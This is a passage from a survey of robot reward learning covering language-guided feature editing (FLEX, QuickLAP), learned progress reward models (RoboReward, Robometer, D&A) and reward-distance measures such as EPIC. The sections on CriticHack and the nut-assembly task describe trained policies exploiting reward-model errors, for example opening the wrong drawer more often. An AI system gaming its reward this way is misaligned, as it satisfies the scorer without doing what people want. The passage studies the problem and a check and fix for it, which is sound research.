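| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods with only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly in most of them. USF is the fairer comparison because it could make any change. Its scores were erratic: 0.99 on one combination, but only 0.64 when it just had to add a feature. Splitting the job into three questions evidently improved GPT-4o's results, though this might matter less with a newer language model.

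The scenarios also show that a short correction can be ambiguous. Three of the kitchen scenarios start with the same two features, distance to the goal and distance to the fridge, and use the same sentence about the stove. But the expected answer is to broaden the stove feature in one, remove the fridge feature in another, and do both in the third. The language model can't tell from the sentence alone which answer is right, so it has to rely on the description of the scene and on its own assumptions.

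The researchers also ran each edit alone in 105 trials. ADD made a mistake in 8.6% of them, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If the mistakes were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. FLEX's rewards were probably higher than that error rate suggests because some mistakes do little harm. MASK can remove a feature that ADD introduced by mistake, and the demonstrations can give an unneeded feature a weight near zero.

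### Five corrections in a row

A home robot will receive many corrections, and each one changes the features that the next one works with. The second experiment tested this with a simulated Franka arm in three tasks. The arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past things that burn, or a bowling ball past things that break. Each task had five stages, with different objects on the table at each. Here is an example sequence from the coffee task.

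| Stage | On the table | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalize to electronics |

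The first correction is a mistake by the person, who doesn't care about the bowl. It does no harm until the third stage, when the bowl pulls the cup towards the laptop.

In the fourth stage, the robot keeps the coffee away from the phone only because the phone is right by the laptop. The person sees the path they wanted and has no reason to object, so the fault stays hidden until somebody takes the laptop away.

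After each correction, the researchers tested the robot's features on all five stages, including earlier ones it might have forgotten and later ones it had not yet seen. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept its high scores. The other methods needed more corrections, then got worse with further ones because they collected irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest stage. FLEX may have succeeded early because GENERALIZE had already broadened the laptop feature at the second stage, in which case the robot would have avoided the phone from the start.

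### Twelve people type their own corrections

Twelve people from a university then typed corrections in their own words. Five of them had little or no experience with robots. Each person used a different method (FLEX, ALGAE or MFE) for each of the three tasks, and gave five corrections per method. They could watch the robot's current motion and a goal motion as often as they liked, and tried to make the current motion match the goal. Afterwards they rated each method on several seven-point scales. FLEX had the highest average on every scale, but only some of the differences were statistically significant.

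| What people rated | FLEX above ALGAE | FLEX above MFE |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what they wanted | p = 0.006 | p = 0.031 |
| Doing the task as they wanted | p = 0.035 | Not significant |
| Avoiding unintended changes | p = 0.047 | Not significant (p = 0.074) |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant |
| Working with them | Not significant | Not significant |

Participants saw all of this motion in simulation, because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically and the researchers didn't want people near it. The researchers analysed the physical arm offline, combining the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real Franka. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. So people's own wording works with real demonstrations, but nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical arm as it moved and watched it respond.

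The study also made the person's job easier than it would be at home, because the researchers chose the preferences and displayed the goal motion. A robot's owner would have to imagine that motion and notice what the robot was doing wrong.

None of the three experiments directly tests the central argument that words specify features better than demonstrations do. The rival methods also used language models to choose features, and no group received extra demonstrations in place of typed corrections. The results are good evidence for having three kinds of edit, but weaker evidence for the central argument.

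### Earlier systems that used language models

Some earlier systems have a language model write the whole reward. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. GPT-4 then gets the best function back with a summary of how training went, and writes 16 revised versions. After five rounds, the rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups Eureka with systems such as Text2Reward, which revises its reward code in response to people's comments.

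Eureka needs a score for success to pick the best reward function. That suits a task like spinning a pen, where the turns can be counted, but the robot has no such score for carrying coffee. Ma and colleagues also had a person guide the revisions with typed comments while a simulated humanoid learned to run. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but steadier. When Eureka started from rewards written by experts, it improved even the poor ones. The researchers suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at building a reward from them, which fits FLEX's division of labour.

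Language-guided abstraction (LGA), like MASK, uses a language model to remove irrelevant features. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 takes an instruction such as "bring me a fruit" and selects the relevant objects. The method hides everything else in the camera image, and the robot learns to imitate demonstrations from what remains. In tests with 18 people, LGA took far less of their time than listing the relevant features by hand, and the robots performed about as well. However, LGA learns a policy, so it has no weights for trading one feature off against another. A follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), also uses the user's preferences to select what to hide.

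ALGAE does learn a reward. It shows GPT-4o a person's demonstration next to the robot's own best path and has it name one feature that explains the difference. ALGAE then writes code for the feature, relearns the weights, and repeats the comparison until the two paths are close. When a simulated arm had to keep coffee away from a laptop that had moved, ALGAE scored 0.93 of normalized reward, compared with 0.38 for a reward learned directly from the 97 numbers describing each state. ALGAE's advantage disappeared when the robot had to avoid a person who had moved. It scored 0.53, the same as a reward written entirely by the language model. In these simulations, ALGAE used the true features to decide when to stop repeating the comparison, which a robot in a home couldn't do.

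*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the same problem as GENERALIZE but leaves the reward unchanged. GPT-4o infers the purpose behind demonstrations by comparing them with paths from a simple planner. When a new object appears, GPT-4o matches it to an object from training that plays the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. A robot that learned about a laptop would treat a phone as if it were the laptop. The purpose matters because it changes which objects count as similar. If someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, modelling clay belongs in the bag too, but a toothbrush doesn't, despite the similar name. On four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than methods that matched objects by appearance or name at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the other two. However,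 GPT-4o sometimes describes the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and GIFT can't detect this.

### "Stay even further away"

FLEX assumes that a correction gives no information about feature weights. Suppose the robot already has a feature for closeness to electronics and the person types "Stay even further away from the laptop". ADD adds no feature because the existing one covers the correction, GENERALIZE has nothing to broaden, and MASK keeps the feature. Since the demonstrations are also unchanged, the robot learns the same weights and takes the same path. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* acknowledges this limitation.

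A larger weight might not be enough. The example code that FLEX gives the language model counts an object only when the robot's hand is within 0.4 units of it. Beyond that distance the feature is zero, so no weight would push the cup further away. The person's request may also require changing the feature's range, which none of the three edits is designed to do.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses words to change weights. The person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. One language model picks out the features that the words concern, and a second suggests how far each weight should move and how confident it is. The new weight for each feature is

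θ_new = θ_old + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is the change in the feature that the push produced, μ is the suggested change in the weight, and σ² is the language model's uncertainty about that suggestion. Λ sets how strongly the robot keeps to the old weight, and is small for features the words concern and large for the rest. When σ² is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule for learning from pushes.

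In the coffee example, one push reduces closeness by 0.3. Let the weight on closeness start at 0, let Λ be 1, and assume plausible values for the language model's suggestions.

| What the person says | μ | σ² | Change due to the push | Change due to the words | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Very large | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| "Stay away!" | −0.5 | 4 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
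| "Stay away from the laptop!" | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −1.20 | −1.26 |

With a weight of −1 on length, the robot takes the detour once the weight on closeness falls below about −0.57. One push lowers it that far with the precise sentence, but not with the vague one. The words also help keep the weight on length from changing, because they don't concern length and its Λ is large.

Abi Nader and colleagues' simulations challenge FLEX's strict division between words and demonstrations. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the weights was 0.59 with steering corrections alone. It fell to 0.30 when words only selected which features to update, and to 0.08 when words also changed the weights. On a simulated arm, selecting features hardly helped (0.100, against 0.102 for physical corrections alone), but letting words change the weights as well reduced the error to 0.044.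 People's words can therefore contain useful information about weights, which FLEX discards. The loss may be smaller for FLEX than these figures suggest, because it learns weights from full demonstrations, which usually contain more information than a few corrections.

Fifteen people then taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices. QuickLAP learned the intended behaviour more accurately than a version without words (p = 0.040) and a version that updated the weights from words alone (p = 0.015). People also preferred it to both, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use. Steering helped because people's words often didn't match the car's features. Some said "move to the right lane" when the car had no feature for a particular lane. Words helped when people steered clumsily, as one person did by turning towards the obstacle while saying "stay away".

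QuickLAP can't add a feature, so if the robot doesn't measure closeness to the laptop, QuickLAP has no weight to adjust when a person mentions it. FLEX could supply the feature and QuickLAP could then adjust its weight, but neither paper tests the combination. QuickLAP also took roughly three to six seconds to process each spoken correction in the studies, and by then an arm may already have carried the cup over the laptop.

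### When common sense is wrong

GENERALIZE works because most people who worry about coffee on a laptop also worry about coffee on a phone. Someone with a waterproof phone may not, and FLEX would then send the robot on pointless detours around it. All the preferences in FLEX's experiments were conventional, concerning heat, fire, breakage and spills, so the experiments didn't measure how often the language model would misjudge an unusual preference. The researchers expect it to fail on personal or counterintuitive ones. Peng, Li and colleagues point out that ALGAE has the same weakness.

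The person can object, but FLEX has no edit that narrows a feature. Protecting only the laptop again would require ADD to introduce a laptop feature and then MASK to remove the electronics feature. GENERALIZE runs between these two steps and might immediately broaden the new feature. Demonstrations could not fully fix this either, because a single weight on closeness to electronics applies to both the phone and the laptop.

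A language model's assumptions do the least harm when the person can see and reject them. In one version of LGA, people review the language model's list of relevant features and add or remove items before the robot learns anything. This still took much less time than writing the list from scratch. FLEX's features have readable names, so a similar check would be easy to add.

Some features are hard to put into words. FLEX's tests involved rigid objects and slow movements, and the researchers expect that soft objects or fast motions may need something besides language. A person who can't describe how a cloth should hang could still guide the robot's arm, as in FERL, or rearrange the scene, as Ngui and colleagues propose.

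## Reward models for many robots: RoboReward and Robometer

FLEX edits a list of features for a task that the robot can already plan. Most robots that learn by reinforcement learning have the more basic problem of finding out whether each attempt worked. Usually a person watches and labels every attempt, or an engineer writes a reward function by hand and adjusts it by trial and error. Either way, the work starts again with each new task. A single reward model that could score a video of any robot against its instruction would remove most of this work. These models usually score progress, meaning how far the robot has got in carrying out the instruction.

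### A score from 1 to 5

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested which kind of score robots learn from best. In three simulated tasks, they trained a vision-language model to predict either success or failure, progress on a five-point scale, or progress as a continuous number. Robots trained on either progress score learned nearly as fast as robots trained on the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure score worked much worse. The team chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one.

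| Score | State of the scene at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

A reward model needs training examples of every score, but large robot datasets consist mostly of successes. The main dataset used here, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million successful demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues turned some of these into examples of failure without filming anything new.

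Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans an instruction for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any that don't fit the scale. Since one video now has several correct scores, the reward model can't do well without using the instruction.

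Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. A video of a robot delivering coffee becomes an example of partial progress if it ends with the coffee halfway across the desk.

The researchers added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, many of them failures, that people had already scored. They then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples.

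### What the benchmark measures

Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. One person checked the score of each episode, and the researchers discarded the episodes that failed the check. They then measured the mean error of 22 models, where predicting 4 when the correct score is 5 is an error of 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Mean error, whole benchmark | Mean error, RoboArena only |
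|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place, ahead of the larger GPT-5, probably overstates its ability, because it planned the made-up failures and approved their scores, and the people who checked those scores could read its reasons for approving them. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, it did slightly worse than the Qwen3-VL model without fine-tuning. Both RoboReward models stayed ahead there.

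The researchers also trained the 4B model without some of the made-up failures.

| Training data for the 4B model | Mean error, whole benchmark | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

The made-up failures cut the overall error by 42%, but they made no real difference on RoboArena's natural failures. Lee and colleagues explain that RoboArena covers only one robot platform, which the model had already seen failing in training, while the rest of the benchmark needs broader experience. However, the failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same relabelling and clipping process as the made-up ones, so the model had practised on the kind of failure it was tested on. This less favourable explanation could also account for the result, and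 the benchmark can't separate the two.

Tests on a real robot provide more independent evidence. A WidowX arm had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pull open a drawer, starting from a policy that nearly always failed. At the end of each practice attempt, it received one reward from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

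| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains over the starting policy are large. The gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain, since it amounts to five trials on one task and two on the other.

Gemini made some elementary mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked it to describe that video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled. It also gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. Training on scores like these teaches a robot to repeat failures and discourages it from repeating successes.

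### Learning from real failures

RoboReward gives one score for a whole attempt. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is designed to score every moment, which shows the robot where it went wrong. Progress in a demonstration with T frames is usually labeled by giving frame t the value t/T, so that it rises steadily from 0 to 1. This doesn't work for failures. If a robot carries a cup halfway, drops it and picks it up again, nobody can say exactly how much progress each frame represents. But the attempt is easy to judge as worse than a successful delivery, so *Robometer* adds comparisons between attempts.

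They collected just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including simulations and many failed attempts, along with videos of people working in kitchens. Robometer is based on the 4B version of Qwen3-VL. During training it receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos, and minimises

loss = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

L_preference is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the better video. L_progress applies only to the first video, where the network spreads its probability over ten levels of progress for each frame. This loss is lower when more of the probability lies near the label. L_success penalises wrong predictions of whether the task is finished at each frame.

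The network processes both videos together before choosing one. When the researchers instead scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, the model became much worse at ranking attempts.

None of the comparisons needed new human labels. The researchers built them in three ways.

| Type of pair | Better video | Worse video |
|---|---|---|
| Different quality | A robot delivers the coffee | A robot tries to deliver the coffee and fails |
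| Different task | A robot does what the instruction says | A robot does some other task well |
| Rewinding | A clip of a demonstration | The same clip, partly or wholly played backwards |

When the two videos in a pair show different tasks, the one showing the wrong task has a progress label of 0 throughout. In a rewound video, the labels fall as the robot appears to undo its work. If the forward clip has labels of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, a rewound version might have 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50.

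### Counting frames or judging progress

Liang and colleagues tested the model in new scenes at three universities. One measure was the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, which is a weak test because a model that only counted frames would get a perfect score. The other measure, Kendall's τ, measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair of attempts is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

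| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The version trained only on progress labels tracked time almost perfectly but was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. *Yuheng* (2026), which presents a newer progress model, criticises time-based labels because they make a model too optimistic when a robot stalls or goes backwards. Robometer still uses such labels, but the comparisons correct much of the problem. Of the three types of pair, rewinding mattered most, and τ fell to 0.48 without it.

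A reward model that detects lost progress can also detect failures during a run. On 100 attempts by a Franka arm, 70 of which failed, Robometer raised an alarm when predicted progress fell over a short stretch of video. Averaged over seven tasks, it caught 77% of failures and raised no alarm on 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward 4B. GPT-5 mini raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of failures. Robometer performed best overall, but its false alarms on 30% of successful runs would be annoying in a household robot.

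The researchers then used the models to train a real Franka arm. One task was to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack. A longer task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on.

| Source of the reward | Bowl | Corn and lid |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

Each run took about 45 minutes. In the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 reported successes were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. All 18 of Robometer's were real. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoboReward, because the researchers used its smaller version and applied it to unfinished attempts, although it was trained to give one score at the end.

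Robometer also helped robots learn from existing recordings. On two tasks where the recordings mixed good and bad attempts, robots trained with its scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

### Newer models, better prompts

The commercial models in the original RoboReward comparison date from 2025. Memmel, Yin and colleagues found in *D&A* (November 2026) that current general-purpose models can outscore both RoboReward and Robometer without training on robot data, if the prompt avoids a common error. Models that know the instruction often report progress whatever the video shows. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was folding it. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much each frame differed from the previous one, so any movement counted as progress.

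D&A (Describe and Assess) splits the job into separate steps. The model first lists the objects in the scene and then, without seeing the instruction, describes what the robot does to them. Finally, it receives the instruction and the description but not the video, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that.

The list of objects was essential, because a description written without knowing the task can leave out the object that matters. On Robometer's test set, asking Gemini 3.7 Flash directly gave a τ of 0.49, splitting the job without the list gave 0.46, and the full method gave 0.63. With stronger models, the full method exceeded Robometer's 0.64, reaching 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT-6 Astra version also had the lowest error on RoboRewardBench.

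D&A also worked on a real arm. The arm was supposed to put fruit in a bowl, but at first it kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. D&A scored the attempts with the cone zero, and after about 90 minutes of practice the arm succeeded every time. With an older prompting method, it succeeded 5% of the time. This test didn't include Robometer.

Specialised models are still cheaper and faster, and Robometer can score a run while it is happening, whereas D&A needs the whole video. Specialised models are also improving. *Yuheng* describes FLORA, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts both the outcome and the quality of each step, and *RoboStep* (2026) proposes tracking progress step by step.

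### When success and failure rise together

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes, as it did in the feeding task of Tien and colleagues. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The policy's scores kept rising, but it never completed the task, a failure that counting successes would reveal.

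In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that counting successes doesn't reveal. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The researchers trained the same starting policy on several rewards, including the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then tested some of the resulting policies on a real Franka arm.

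| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training raised the success rate with every reward, but with Robometer and RoboReward, the robot also opened the wrong drawer far more often.

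The problem wasn't visible in Robometer's overall accuracy either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved very little and were easy to score. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It could recognise that a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the right one. Robometer may have had a perfect record in the bowl task because a bowl looks less like the objects around it than one drawer looks like another.

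The mathematics explains why both outcomes become more common. If training maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the best new policy is

P_new(τ) ∝ P_old(τ) · exp(r(τ) / c)

where r(τ) is the reward model's score for trajectory τ, and a larger c keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour. This has the same exponential form as the noisily rational model. At the start of training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

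The drawer results show how this works. Suppose every attempt with the same outcome gets that outcome's average score, and c is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share predicted by the formula | Share measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The pattern doesn't depend on the value of c, which is only an illustration. Other failures score so low that training replaces them with anything that scores higher, including wrong-drawer failures.

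This suggests a check before training. Someone records a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, labels the wrong-object failures, and compares the failures' average score with that of the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. The robot's rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine cases they tried, including seven where they made the prediction before training. They haven't tried it on the newer prompted models.

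They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. Trained this way, the simulated arm succeeded 31.3% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 16.0% of the time, about the same as with the true completion reward.

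However, the repair could hide something a person cares about. If a robot told to bring the coffee shoves a laptop aside on its way, the simulator puts the laptop back before Robometer scores the scene, because the instruction didn't name it. The robot is therefore not penalized for moving it.

### Progress is not a preference

RoboReward's scores reflect the judgement of GPT-5 mini and of the people who scored RoboArena, along with the assumption that every demonstration deserves a 5. Most of Robometer's scores come from the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress and finishes at 1. The researchers watched ten videos from each data source to decide when a task was finished. None of these scores came from asking a person which of two successful ways of doing a task they preferred.

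RoboReward's scale depends only on the final state. The cup ends up in the same place whether the robot carries the coffee over the laptop without spilling it (path A) or around the laptop (path B), so both paths should score 5. A model of human choice based on these scores would predict that a person chooses each path half the time, but the person in the coffee example prefers path B.

The way Liang and colleagues used Robometer in training would actively favour path A. At each step the robot receives −1 plus the predicted progress, and the −1 disappears on the step that completes the task. Suppose path A takes 10 steps and path B takes 14, and Robometer predicts t/T exactly. The progress scores add up to (T + 1)/2, so ignoring any discount for delay,

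total for A = −9 + 5.5 = −3.5

total for B = −13 + 7.5 = −5.5

The robot learns to go over the laptop because it is faster.

The person could put the preference in the instruction, such as "bring the coffee without passing over the laptop". Robometer's test data include a similar task, in which an arm has to put down a computer mouse while avoiding another object. Robometer's scores also depend on how detailed the instruction is. When a robot made coffee in several stages, predicted progress tended to stall if the instruction was short but rose steadily if it listed the steps. But people rarely state such preferences in advance. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that D&A, which scores a written description, has trouble with exact distances, which could include the difference between a cup 10 centimetres from a laptop and one 30 centimetres away.

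It is still reasonable to count these models as part of alignment, because a person who asks a robot to open a drawer wants that drawer opened, whatever else they want. A model that judges this reliably saves them from labelling hundreds of attempts, and they can use the time to teach the robot their own preferences. Robometer can also adapt to new data. Fine-tuning it on a dataset of about 11,000 successes and failures raised its τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79 and took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning might also work with comparisons that reflect a person's tastes instead of success and failure labels. Freeform Preference Learning trained a similar network on a few hundred pairs of videos, though for one task at a time.

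A robot can earn a high progress score while behaving in ways the person would hate. It might grip a cup too hard, pass too close to someone's face or frighten a pet. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't measure contact forces, so it may miss a problem until the effects become visible, and that it has no separate output for safety. Reinforcement learning makes these gaps more serious because it favours whatever behaviour finishes the task soonest.

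A progress score seems best treated as one feature of a person's reward rather than the whole of it. In the coffee example, the robot could add a weighted feature for closeness to the laptop, which is 0.8 on path A and 0.1 on path B. Path A leads by 2 points on progress, so the robot would take path B, around the laptop, if the weight on closeness were below about −2.9. It would have to learn that weight from the person's corrections, comparisons or words. Neither the RoboReward nor the Robometer experiments tried such a combination.

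## Measuring whether a reward matches a person

The studies so far have judged robots by how well they predict people's choices, how often they succeed, how much reward they miss and how people rate them. These measures can disagree because they test different things. A robot has a representation, a reward built on it, and behaviour that follows from the reward. A robot that measures both path length and closeness to the laptop has the person's features but may weight them wrongly. A robot with the right weights may still carry the coffee over the laptop because its planner missed the detour. A robot can also behave well with a bad reward. The robot that mistook the person's detours for a preference for long paths also goes around the laptop.

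### Comparing representations

In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues score the match between the robot's representation φ_R and the person's representation φ_H with

ψ = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of dimensions in φ_R)

Both representations turn a situation into a list of numbers. The matrix F converts the robot's list into an estimate of the person's list by taking weighted sums, and the formula uses the F that gives the smallest squared error over all situations. A higher score is better. The designer chooses λ.

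The formula comes from four requirements. The representation should capture everything relevant to the task, which the error term measures, and leave out whatever is irrelevant, so the formula penalises size. Learning the representation should take as little of the person's time and effort as possible, so F can only take weighted sums. A large neural network could translate between very different representations, but fitting it would require many labels from the person. People should also be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this, but a robot that can estimate the person's representation can at least show them examples labelled with its estimates.

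Suppose the person thinks about coffee deliveries in terms of path length and closeness to the laptop. The robot makes three trips: path A over the laptop, path B around it, and path B again after someone moves the wooden bowl from beside the laptop to the left side of the desk. With λ = 0.1, four sets of robot features score as follows.

| Robot's features | Error on the first two trips | Error on all three | Score ψ on all three |
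|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.52 |
| Length, bowl | 0 | 0.24 | −0.44 |
| Length, laptop | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Length, laptop, bowl | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

On the first two trips, closeness to the bowl is a perfect substitute for closeness to the laptop, and the two differ only on the third trip. The ranking also depends on λ, because the robot that ignores the laptop would get the best score if λ were above 0.42.

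The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe φ_H. The example works because it states what the person attends to, as researchers do in simulations. They can ask real people for labels, but people give numerical feature values imprecisely, so FERL asks for traced motions instead. Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to solve their formula, and they found only a few studies that measured anything like it. In one, Mycal Tucker and colleagues (not the exoskeleton researchers) found that an embedding trained on human task data and proxy tasks was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. Another study compared rewards built on the representations. Rewards built on FERL's features had a third of the error of those built on raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. Such figures are reliable only if the researchers correctly assumed what the person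 had in mind.

### Different numbers, same task

Two reward functions can look very different and still describe the same task. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus or penalty to each step according to the states it connects:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here the robot takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, γ is the discount factor, and h is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Suppose the coffee robot starts five steps from the desk and loses a point for every step until it delivers the cup. Let γ be 1 and h be minus the number of steps left.

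| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the desk | −1 | 0 |
| One step away from it | −1 | −2 |
| Direct trip, 5 steps | −5 | 0 |
| Trip with one step back, 7 steps | −7 | −2 |

The shaped reward indicates at every step whether the robot is getting closer, so engineers often use shaping to speed up learning. The direct trip still scores two points higher, because over a whole trip the formula adds and subtracts the potential of every intermediate state, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

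A fair comparison of rewards therefore has to ignore scaling and shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers do this with pseudometrics, which are distances that can be zero between two rewards whose values differ.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead, because training may fail even when the reward is right and may succeed when it is wrong. Suppose a person wants a robot to carry coffee around the left of a laptop if possible, otherwise around the right, and over the top only as a last resort. A robot that has learned the order left, top, right will behave correctly while the left is clear, but if a box blocks the left, it will carry the coffee over the laptop.

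### EPIC: correct the rewards, then correlate them

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no trained policy. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. In words, EPIC adds the average reward for steps that start where this step ended, subtracts the average for steps that start where it started, and subtracts the overall average. Raising the potential of the starting state lowers both the step's own reward and the average that EPIC subtracts, so the change cancels.

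In a small example, the robot is either at the desk or away from it, and earns one point for each step that ends at the desk. The shaped reward uses a potential of 2 at the desk and 0 away from it, with γ = 1.

| Step | Original | Shaped | Either one after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Away to desk | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Desk to away | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Desk to desk | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

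For the shaped step from away to desk, the calculation is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance. In the example the distance is 0, but without the correction it would have been 0.29.

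The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward a robot can lose by optimizing the learned one. This limit is loose. It equals the distance multiplied by the size of the true reward and by 16K / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and K is at least 1. K grows if the sample under-represents the steps that good policies take. With γ = 0.99, 16K / (1 − γ) is at least 1,600.

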